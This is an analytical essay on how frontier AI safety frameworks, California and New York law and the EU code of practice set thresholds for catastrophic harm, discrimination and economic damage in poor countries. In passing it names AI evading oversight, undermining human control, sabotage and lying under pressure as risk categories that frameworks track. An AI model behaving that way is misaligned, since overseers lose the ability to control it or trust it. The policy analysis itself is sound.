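Anthropic once had nearly the same threshold as OpenAI. Its first policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Secondary sources still cite those figures, but they no longer apply. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), catastrophic risk means roughly the worst harm that advanced AI could do, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

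A definition in words avoids false precision. It also doesn't measure a disaster in dollars, which would make the same destruction count for less in a poor country. But it is hard to tell what it covers. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one small country would clearly have met the 2023 figures. Whether it would destabilise "global systems" is debatable, and might depend on how closely that country was tied to the world economy.

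The policy's four capability thresholds make the definition more concrete. They cover:

- help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-funded teams to develop new ones
- sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily
- the automation of research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons

When Anthropic refers to severe harm from new weapons, it means events at least as bad as COVID-19. Unlike OpenAI and Google, it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

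Anthropic must also explain in each Risk Report how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. This explanation gives outsiders more to dispute than a fixed list would, but it doesn't give them a say in the decision.

### Google DeepMind's lower levels and xAI's release criteria

Google published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company acts. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

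A model reaches Google's level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in severe harm. Google could then release the model only if an internal body judged the remaining risk acceptable, using a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough). Manipulation could therefore stop a release at Google, a possibility that OpenAI removed from its own process in 2025.

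Google describes its manipulation level as exploratory. It also argues against costly protection for the weights of a model that reaches this level, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This argument resembles OpenAI's reasons for prioritising instantaneous harms and has a similar weakness. Countries without independent newspapers or a trusted election authority are less able to defend themselves, so the argument may be least true for the people most exposed to manipulation.

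In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One level covers models that could help people with few or moderate resources carry out smaller attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough situational awareness and ability to evade oversight that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Both require extra assessment and proportionate safeguards, but not the safety case required for a critical level.

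This widens the framework's scope, since an attack on one railway station could now count under it even if the harm fell short of severe. But Google has not set a tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it may add more such levels later, so a model that could help someone shut down a single rural hospital might not reach any threshold. Google also gives no figure for "significant" or "severe", which leaves the company to decide how many victims each requires.

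When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can take rival models into account. If another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, Google's own release is likely to add little risk. But if several companies reason this way, each may be right that its own release adds little while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI has a similar clause with tighter conditions. It may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

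xAI, which makes the Grok models, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It dealt with malicious use, above all for weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, and with loss of control over a model. Its criteria for release were numerical. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. These figures describe how the model behaves and say nothing about how many people might be hurt, or which people. The limit on lying is also very lenient.

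### The legal bars and the single-incident rule

California set a much lower threshold than OpenAI did. Under Senate Bill 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Deaths from bad medical advice would fall outside the definition even if 60 people died on the same day.

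The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final amendments made its definition broadly match California's.

OpenAI responded to these laws, and to the EU's code of practice, with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". California also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI doesn't mention here. A chemical attack that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would therefore meet California's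 threshold but not OpenAI's example, although the word "include" means the framework could still cover it.

| Policy or law | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
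| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems; no figures |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe" harm, with a lower "significant" tier for some risks; no figures |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use such as weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure; loss of control |
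| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Broadly the same as California |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's own threshold is about 40 times the legal one for deaths and 200 times for money. But the legal threshold applies to each incident separately, so it can sometimes be harder to meet. If 3,000 people died in separate incidents, one in each, the total would reach OpenAI's figure, but no incident would meet the legal threshold.

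Suppose a model's errors kill ten people a month in separate accidents. After ten years 1,200 people have died, but no accident has killed more than one person, so the harm is still far below the threshold of 50 deaths. The same applies to financial losses. If fraudsters used a model to take $2,000 from each of a million people, the victims would lose $2 billion in total, but no incident would exceed $2,000.

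Much depends on what counts as one incident. A court might treat a coordinated fraud as a single event, and a lawyer for bereaved families might argue that one faulty update was the incident that caused all the deaths. Both interpretations require an identifiable common cause, which slow, scattered harms often lack.

Lawmakers had practical reasons to write the rule this way. Investigators can trace one disaster back to a model more easily than thousands of small events with several causes each, where they would have to judge the model's contribution case by case. But the single-incident rule excludes harms that add up over time. It favours people who would die together in an attack over people who are harmed separately, at home or at work.

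### The case for a narrow scope

None of these companies claims that the harms in its framework are the only ones that matter. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other concerns elsewhere. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to safety practices that address other risks.

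There are good reasons to limit which harms can trigger a safety framework. A framework can delay a company's most valuable product, and only a few people have the expertise and authority to run it. If every kind of harm could trigger it, those people would spend most of their time on frequent, smaller cases, and managers would be tempted to weaken the whole process so that it stopped interfering with ordinary releases.

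Different harms may also need different safeguards. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives biased answers, but it can't recall a pathogen that someone made with a model's help, so testing before release is much more valuable for biological risks. For influence operations, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand, because the danger depends on how people use the model. That is plausible, since a persuasive message looks much the same whether a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence service sends it.

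### Whether anything else can stop a release

The weak point in this defence is the claim that other work covers the remaining harms. A company can "cover" a harm by studying it, forbidding users to cause it, or training the model to avoid it. It can also refuse to release the model until the risk is low enough, which is the only one of these measures that serves the same purpose as a capability threshold.

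Usage policies are rules for customers, so they apply only once a model is released to them. They work best against users who set out to hurt someone else, because the company can block their accounts. They do much less for someone who comes to depend on a chatbot, because that person has broken no rule. In 2025, OpenAI assigned persuasion risks partly to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Neither usage policies nor the Model Spec sets a level of harm at which the company would withhold a model.

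Companies do test for some of these harms and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains baseline tests of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update on 3 October 2025 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. This large improvement came when people were already using the model. The addendum also compares the results with those of the 15 August version, but such a comparison can show that a model has improved without showing that it is good enough to release.

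In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the mental health tests take up at most a page of the health chapter. The Preparedness Framework chapter begins more than fifty pages later. A bad result in the health chapter wouldn't count as crossing one of the framework's High or Critical thresholds, though it might well worry OpenAI's managers.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. To guide that decision, it describes three tiers of model ability for the first three risks. It has no tiers for manipulation, where it says its approach is still at an early stage, so it has not published the point at which manipulation risk would stop a release.

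Anthropic differs again because even a harm covered by its framework doesn't guarantee a halt. It presents its stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It commits to delaying development or release in two situations: when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic makes few firm promises to stop for either catastrophic risks or other harms, so the main difference is that catastrophic risks get far more scrutiny, including regular published reports and, in some cases, outside review.

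Companies can also hold back a model that hasn't crossed a published threshold. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Such discretion could protect people whom the frameworks leave out, but those people can't know in advance whether it will, and they have no commitment to point to if it doesn't.

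Google has shown that a company can set a release threshold for a present harm outside its framework for severe risks. In its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it reported that the model had met the child safety thresholds required for launch, which its expert teams had developed. It didn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. Child abuse would probably not pass OpenAI's five tests, because it happens one child at a time and was common long before 2021.

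## Discrimination in the NVIDIA and Cohere frameworks and the EU code

Most AI companies choose to leave discrimination out of their safety frameworks. But NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases its own models, lists it as a hazard, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses it as the first example in its table of potential harms. Drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI included it on a compulsory list until March 2025, when it was moved to an optional one.

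### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

In NVIDIA's framework, which has applied since August 2025, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, name four hazards that frontier models may present. These are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination", which covers bias and unlawful discrimination. NVIDIA gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

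Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (very low probability) | 4 (high probability) |
| Duration | 0.5 (transient) | 2 (permanent) |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual or cumulative) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 0.5 (easy to detect) | 2 (hidden fault) |
| Predictability | 0.5 (localised) | 2 (random) |

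Suppose a model used in hiring quietly marks down applicants from one ethnic group. An assessor might rate this as highly probable (4), permanent for those who lose the job (2), gradual (0.5), hidden (2) and localised (0.5), since it always affects the same group. The score would be 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25. A cyberattack with a low probability (2) and the highest rating on everything else would score 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. But the result depends heavily on how the assessor describes the harm. If the assessor described the discrimination as a series of sudden rejections instead of a slow harm to a group, its speed of onset would rise to 2 and its score to 40, above the cyberattack's.

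The formula also omits the number of victims and how badly each one is hurt, because NVIDIA measures severity only by duration and speed. This avoids a problem with OpenAI's threshold, which excludes small groups however much they suffer, but it also means that a hazard affecting ten people could get the same score as one affecting ten million. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact scores matter less than comparisons between models and types of risk. Their example, a disinformation hazard whose score falls from 49 to 5 after safeguards, seems to be purely illustrative, since no combination of the published ratings produces 49.

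Once a team has scored a hazard, it chooses safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and records the results in the model's documentation. NVIDIA doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard for discrimination or give a score at which the team must stop.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts NVIDIA's framework as one of two exceptions among frameworks that otherwise lack triggers for discriminatory harm, and describes unlawful discrimination at scale as leading to mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. But the framework itself, by Simkin and colleagues, bases that review on a model's risk level. The committee, which can be NVIDIA's own, must approve any model at the highest of five levels, whether or not anyone has flagged discrimination. A model's level is the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy.

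NVIDIA puts all frontier models at level 5. But a text generator built for a bank that cannot act by itself would apparently be at level 2, because NVIDIA puts both text generation and financial services there. At that level, engineers only have to document their test results. A biased lending model could therefore go on sale without the committee seeing it, though lending is one of the areas where discrimination does the most damage.

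NVIDIA also states in the framework that it is not developing frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. In 2026 it advertised "frontier-level intelligence" for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The two statements are compatible because a model can match the frontier without exceeding it. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities would reach level 5 whether or not it counted as a frontier model.

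### Cohere and harm in ordinary use

Cohere starts from how its customers use its models. Version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (Cohere, 2025) divides risks into malicious use and harmful outputs in "ordinary, non-malicious use". The second category is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm, and it includes mistakes that hurt a person or a group.

Cohere's main example is a model that summarises CVs for a hiring manager. Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high, because one person could lose a job and, at scale, whole groups could suffer. It rates help with malware as unlikely in the same business settings, though potentially more severe. Cohere also notes that a safeguard can itself discriminate, for instance if a model refuses more often to summarise CVs that aren't in English.

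Cohere says it chose these risks over catastrophic ones because research on dangerous capabilities is too immature, and studies of biological risk have not systematically compared language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. That criticism was reasonable in February 2025. It is much less convincing now for cyberattacks, since OpenAI's Astra reached the "Critical" level in 2026, but this doesn't weaken Cohere's case for including discrimination.

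Cohere comes closer than NVIDIA to having a trigger. Its "bright line" for releasing a model is that tests show no significant regression from the versions it has already launched. The tests include BOLD, a public benchmark for biased language. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision.

This line measures a new model only against Cohere's earlier ones, so if an earlier model discriminated, a new one could do so just as much and still pass. Small changes could also add up if Cohere compared each model only with the one before. If each of five releases overlooked one more qualified woman in every hundred than the last, and Cohere judged each change insignificant, the fifth would overlook five more in every hundred than the model before the first. Cohere doesn't define "significant" or set an absolute limit on unequal treatment.

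Neither NVIDIA nor Cohere has published a fixed level of discrimination that would stop a release. In METR's December 2025 comparison, they are also two of the three companies without capability thresholds; the third is Naver, a South Korean internet company. The frameworks that include discrimination therefore lack the thresholds that give other frameworks much of their force.

### How the EU code made discrimination optional

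The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but the definition also covers negative effects on fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. The code's drafters had to decide how to treat discrimination, which clearly affects fundamental rights but can also be caused by less advanced models.

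In its first draft, from November 2024, the EU code listed large-scale discrimination as one of six types of systemic risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought this was too narrow. It objected to "large-scale" because the term could sideline discrimination against small minorities, whom anti-discrimination law exists to protect. It also objected to limiting the risk to "illegal" discrimination, since EU law doesn't recognise every ground on which people are treated unfairly, such as their social and economic status.

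CDT Europe also argued, more broadly, that the drafters ranked speculative dangers above well-documented harms. It saw little sign that models at the time added much to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. As with Cohere's doubts, the part about cyberattacks is now out of date, but CDT Europe's evidence of bias in existing models didn't depend on that claim.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. Its concerns were the use of models in important automated decisions and the possibility that a single model would pass on the same discriminatory patterns to many products built on it. The draft also included the considerations behind its list. Some of these, such as the speed of a harm and whether anyone can reverse it, favour sudden catastrophes. Another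 was whether the model's developer can meaningfully assess the risk. So at this stage the drafters seem to have thought that a developer could test for discrimination before anyone used its model to make a decision.

They changed course in the third draft, in March 2025. Only four risks remained compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
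- harmful manipulation

Discrimination moved to an optional list, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and damage to the environment. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, blamed the change on corporate pressure. Two of the three had taken part in the drafting, and the third had helped to write the AI Act. They reported that a participant at a workshop on the draft spoke of the need to reduce requirements on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovations. Civil society groups also objected to the change in a joint letter to the European Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

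Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, also criticised the draft in *EU AI Act* (2025) for enshrining two of "the most problematic categories" of systemic risk while weakening transparency, which the company thought would be bad for smaller developers.

For each compulsory risk, a company had to define a level it considered unacceptable and have a process for deciding not to release a model that reached it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that, because of the change, this safeguard would not apply to discrimination. External assessors wouldn't make up for this, since they only had to examine the risks the company itself had identified.

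The final code of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks. Signatories must also consider other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide whether their model poses any that count as systemic. Discrimination comes under fundamental rights, so a company must consider it. But if the company concludes that discrimination isn't specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has no further duties regarding it under this part of the code.

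The third draft required measurable risk levels only for the four named risks. The final version, as quoted by METR, improves on this by asking for levels for "each identified systemic risk". A company that identified discrimination as a systemic risk would therefore need a standard for how much was acceptable. That standard would be hard to write because the code defines these levels by a model's capabilities and treats its propensities as an optional addition. Discrimination is mostly a propensity, since a model can rank women below equally qualified men without having gained a dangerous skill.

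Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told the IAPP that important provisions on fundamental rights had survived in the code (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). He said that companies had won important concessions and had no excuse not to uphold the code. But he and several other members of the parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency.

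### Whether other laws cover discrimination

The third draft acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but said they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". There is a good case for this, because whether a model discriminates depends on its use. The same model might write poems for one customer and rank job applicants for another, and only the second use can deny someone a job because of her race. The employer chooses the criteria and makes the decision, so it is natural to hold the employer responsible. Unlike a release threshold, a court can also award compensation to the rejected applicant.

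CDT replied that most of these laws don't reach the company that made the model. The AI Act's rules on fundamental rights largely apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool, rather than to the models inside them. The maker of a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the model, the system's maker may be able to do little about it. Only public authorities and some private organisations must carry out separate fundamental rights impact assessments. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to assess their risks only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

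Timing is the other difficulty. Some duties on high-risk systems apply before an employer starts using one, but by then the underlying model is already on the market. Anti-discrimination law usually comes later still, after someone has lost a job or a flat. That person then has to suspect that software was involved and find evidence of how it treated other people. The developer could look for a pattern of unfair rejections once, before release. If 500 employers then use the model, each may unfairly reject only a handful of people, and no single employer's records will show the full pattern.

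CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for newer models, some discrimination falls within even the drafters' narrow reading of the Act.

These arguments support testing models before release as well as regulating their use, but they don't establish where the threshold should be. A general test can't predict how every employer will use a model, and a company whose model passed might treat the result as proof that its customers had nothing to check.

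### What developers test and report

Bias tests can cover only the groups their designers thought to include. Simkin and colleagues name two such tests, BBQ and BOLD. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, describes two people from different groups and asks a question the text may not answer, such as which of them is bad at maths. A biased model falls back on a stereotype instead of answering that it can't tell. The questions cover nine characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion and sexual orientation, and reflect stereotypes common in the United States. Caste isn't among them, so a good score is little evidence of how a model would treat a Dalit applicant in India. BOLD gives a model the start of a sentence on a subject such as a profession or a religion and measures how the model completes it. A model could do well on both tests and still mark down applicants who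 write in a particular dialect.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) is the most thorough study of what developers report. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. It scores each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means no mention of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the results.

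Developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77, and outside evaluations 2.64. These scores measure how much detail a report contains, not the quality of the tests. The gap is real but probably exaggerated, because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies on these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A paper about bias will nearly always describe its bias tests in detail, whereas a company's report gets a zero for any subject it leaves out.

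The differences between developers are easier to interpret, because all of them had the opportunity to report on the same subjects at release.

| Developer | Bias | Unequal performance | Average of all seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.32 |

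Cohere did well on both measures of discrimination, as one might expect from its framework. Google did better than Cohere on bias, even though Google's framework has no threshold for discrimination. Companies can evidently test for bias and publish the results without including bias in their frameworks.

Reporting on bias has also fluctuated. The average score fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, the last in the study and the highest since early 2023. That quarter included only 11 models, so the rise may not mark a lasting recovery. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models but only vaguely on its most recent release.

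Their ten interviews with developers suggest some reasons. One company interviewee said that bias was not a priority and that they downplayed it "given the current political climate". Another participant said that companies focused on toxic content because it threatened their reputations more than bias and unequal performance did. Practical obstacles include a lack of good tests and of staff to run them. One company interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business results, "or if regulation forces us".

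## A damage threshold applied to Kenya, Britain and São Tomé

OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm, "hundreds of billions of dollars", is hardest to reach in countries where property is cheap and wages are low. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a threshold means for Kenya and proposes one that depends on the size of each country's economy. Five of the paper's nine authors work at the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Its wider concern is that companies test models under Western conditions and may miss ways the same models could cause a disaster elsewhere.

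### A $200 billion loss in two countries

Ireri and colleagues imagine a disaster that causes $200 billion in damage, first in Kenya and then in Britain.

| | Kenya | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output (GDP) | About $130 billion | About $3.6 trillion |
| Loss as a share of GDP | About 150% | About 6% |
| Foreign reserves | $10 billion | $175 billion |
| Loss remaining after spending all reserves | $190 billion | $25 billion |

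They expect that Kenya would risk a currency collapse and probably need an international bailout lasting decades. Britain could borrow the remaining $25 billion, and insurers would cover much of the damage.

The comparison with reserves is the weaker part of this argument, because central banks hold foreign reserves mainly to pay for imports and support the currency, and Britain would probably borrow to rebuild instead of spending its reserves. But the comparison with GDP is enough to show the difference in scale. A disaster confined to Kenya could cause $200 billion in damage only by destroying a large part of what Kenyans own.

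Harm in Kenya can still meet OpenAI's threshold. Damage across several countries can add up to hundreds of billions of dollars, and thousands of deaths would qualify regardless of the economic damage. The threshold mainly misses disasters that ruin a poor country's economy without killing thousands of people, such as an attack that disabled its payment systems for weeks.

### Five per cent of GDP

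Ireri and colleagues would count an economic loss as critical if it reached 5% of a country's GDP. That is $6.5 billion for Kenya, $180 billion for Britain, and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, an island nation with the smallest economy in Africa. They chose 5% because a country could probably recover from such a loss, while a much lower figure would include too many ordinary setbacks. They accept that the exact level is debatable, and recommend that AI companies adopt this threshold or a comparable one.

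The 5% rule would, awkwardly, exclude some disasters in rich countries that meet OpenAI's present threshold. US GDP is around $30 trillion, so the American threshold would be about $1.5 trillion, and a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage there would not meet it. The new threshold would exceed $200 billion in any economy larger than $4 trillion.

The European Union's Solidarity Fund, which helps member states after disasters, avoids this problem. A natural disaster qualifies if the direct damage exceeds 0.6% of gross national income or €3 billion in 2011 prices, whichever is lower, according to the European Commission's *EUSF thresholds 2020 for major health emergencies* (2020). A Commission guide to the fund lists 2018 thresholds of €288 million for Bulgaria and €3.446 billion for Italy. An AI company could similarly use 5% of GDP or $200 billion, whichever was lower. The American threshold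 would then stay at $200 billion, while Kenya's would fall to $6.5 billion.

In very small economies, the threshold could instead be too low. Tuvalu's GDP is below $100 million, so its threshold would be less than $5 million, which a single bank fraud could exceed. Companies usually release a model in many countries at once, so the lowest national threshold could control its release in all of them. A company could avoid this by having national thresholds trigger closer study instead of a halt, much as Google's Tracked Capability Levels require extra assessment but not a full safety case.

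Ireri and colleagues adjust their monetary threshold for the size of a country, but not their casualty threshold, which is thousands dead or gravely injured over months, or hundreds within weeks. They based the casualty threshold on recent atrocities and conflicts, such as the killing of hundreds of civilians in about a day in Axum, Ethiopia, in 2020, and at least 3,000 deaths over five months after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election. São Tomé and Príncipe has only about 240,000 people, according to the World Bank's *Sao Tome and Principe*, so 2,000 deaths there would be 0.8% of the population. The same share of Kenya's population would be about 450,000 people. But there is a good reason to use a fixed number, since a percentage would make each death in a large country count for less.

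### Protecting countries or protecting people

A similar objection applies to the 5% rule for money, which protects countries equally but people unequally. If everyone in São Tomé and Príncipe lost 5% of a year's income, the loss would meet the country's threshold. If 240,000 people in Britain lost a whole year's income, the total would be about $13 billion, far below Britain's threshold of $180 billion. One can defend this unequal treatment of people on the grounds that the rest of Britain could support those 240,000, whereas São Tomé and Príncipe would depend on foreign aid.

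One alternative is to set the same loss per resident everywhere. A $200 billion loss in Britain is about $2,920 for each of its 68.5 million people. The IMF puts Kenya's population at 54.3 million, so the same loss per person would total $158 billion there, which is still more than Kenya's annual GDP.

Another alternative is to give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. British officials can already do this when they appraise public spending. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the formula is:

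Welfare weight = (median income of the nation ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size. The reasoning is that an extra pound matters more to someone who has few of them. Economists often represent the welfare, U, that a person gets from spending an amount c as:

U = (c^(1−μ) − 1) ÷ (1 − μ)

HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* explains that μ controls how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. (When μ is 1, U is the logarithm of c.) The slope of U, c^−μ, is the value of one more pound. The welfare weight is the slope at the group's income divided by the slope at the national median income, with μ set at 1.3. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, so a loss of £1 to that group counts as £2.50.

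HM Treasury designed the weights for groups within Britain, but the same formula can compare countries, with GDP per person as a rough substitute for median income. ACCIÓ's *Kenya*, from Catalonia's trade agency, gives an IMF estimate of $2,305 per person for 2024. The British figure for that year was $53,191, according to CEIC's *United Kingdom Real GDP Growth*. The calculation is then:

- Kenya's weight relative to Britain = (53,191 ÷ 2,305)^1.3 = 23.08^1.3 ≈ 59
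- Kenya's threshold = $200 billion ÷ 59 ≈ $3.4 billion

The next table compares the methods. The last two start from a $200 billion loss in Britain.

| Method | Britain | Kenya | São Tomé and Príncipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total everywhere | $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 5% of GDP | $180 billion | $6.5 billion | $41 million |
| Same loss per resident | $200 billion | $158 billion | $700 million |
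| Welfare weight | $200 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.7 billion |

A threshold per resident adjusts for a country's small population but not its poverty, while welfare weights adjust only for poverty, which is why they give São Tomé and Príncipe a threshold of nearly seven times its GDP. Using both would give about $2.7 billion for Kenya and $20 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, each a little under half of what the 5% rule gives. The 5% rule is therefore a reasonable shortcut for comparing countries, and it needs only one published figure for each.

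The 5% rule works less well within a country. If a million Kenyans with average incomes lost a whole year's income, the total would be $2.3 billion, about a third of the national threshold. The rule also counts a dollar lost by a Nairobi banker the same as one lost by a subsistence farmer, whereas welfare weights can count the farmer's loss more heavily. For Kenyans with half the country's average income, the weight would rise to about 146, and a loss of $1.4 billion would be enough.

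However, these weights depend heavily on the choice of μ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, which would put Kenya's threshold at $8.7 billion, $3.4 billion and $1.8 billion respectively. Prices are also lower in Kenya, so incomes buy more than they would at market exchange rates, but a dollar's worth of damage also destroys more. Adjusting for both, using purchasing-power figures from CEIC's *Kenya Forecast* and Statistics Times' *GDP of United Kingdom*, lowers the weight from 59 to roughly 44. The formula also assumes that losses are small relative to income, so it understates the harm when people lose most of what they have.

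Even supporters of welfare weights hesitate to use such large ones. Dan Acland, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends a maximum of 5 in Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). He worries that very high weights would let effects on the poorest people outweigh everything else and discredit the method. He also says that researchers know little about the value of a dollar to American households with incomes below about $14,000 or above $140,000, adjusted for taxes, benefits and household size. Kenya's average income is far below $14,000. A maximum weight of 5 would give Kenya a threshold of $40 billion, nearly a third of its GDP.

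So welfare weights are better for comparing groups than for setting a precise limit. HM Treasury requires officials to show weighted and unweighted results side by side, and an AI company could do the same. Its managers would then see when a loss that looked small in dollars fell on people who could least afford it.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure in a clinic

Ireri and colleagues also want companies to consider how a disaster would unfold in a particular place. They model risk as a combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, a framework from research on existential and global catastrophic risk. They illustrate this with the campaign against malaria that the World Health Organization began in 1955.

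The campaign aimed to eradicate malaria, mainly through sustained spraying, and its organisers adapted it little from place to place. It succeeded in many regions but failed in others, including Africa. According to Ireri and colleagues, the hazard was the same, but Africa was more vulnerable because its health systems were weak and still had to treat patients while the money went to eradication. Exposure was also greater, since malaria was widespread in areas with few health services. In 2021 malaria was the fourth leading cause of death in Africa but was not among the top five on any other continent.

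The hazard probably differed as well, because the main malaria mosquitoes in tropical Africa spread the disease unusually efficiently. This is another reason not to assume that a method proven in one place will work in another.

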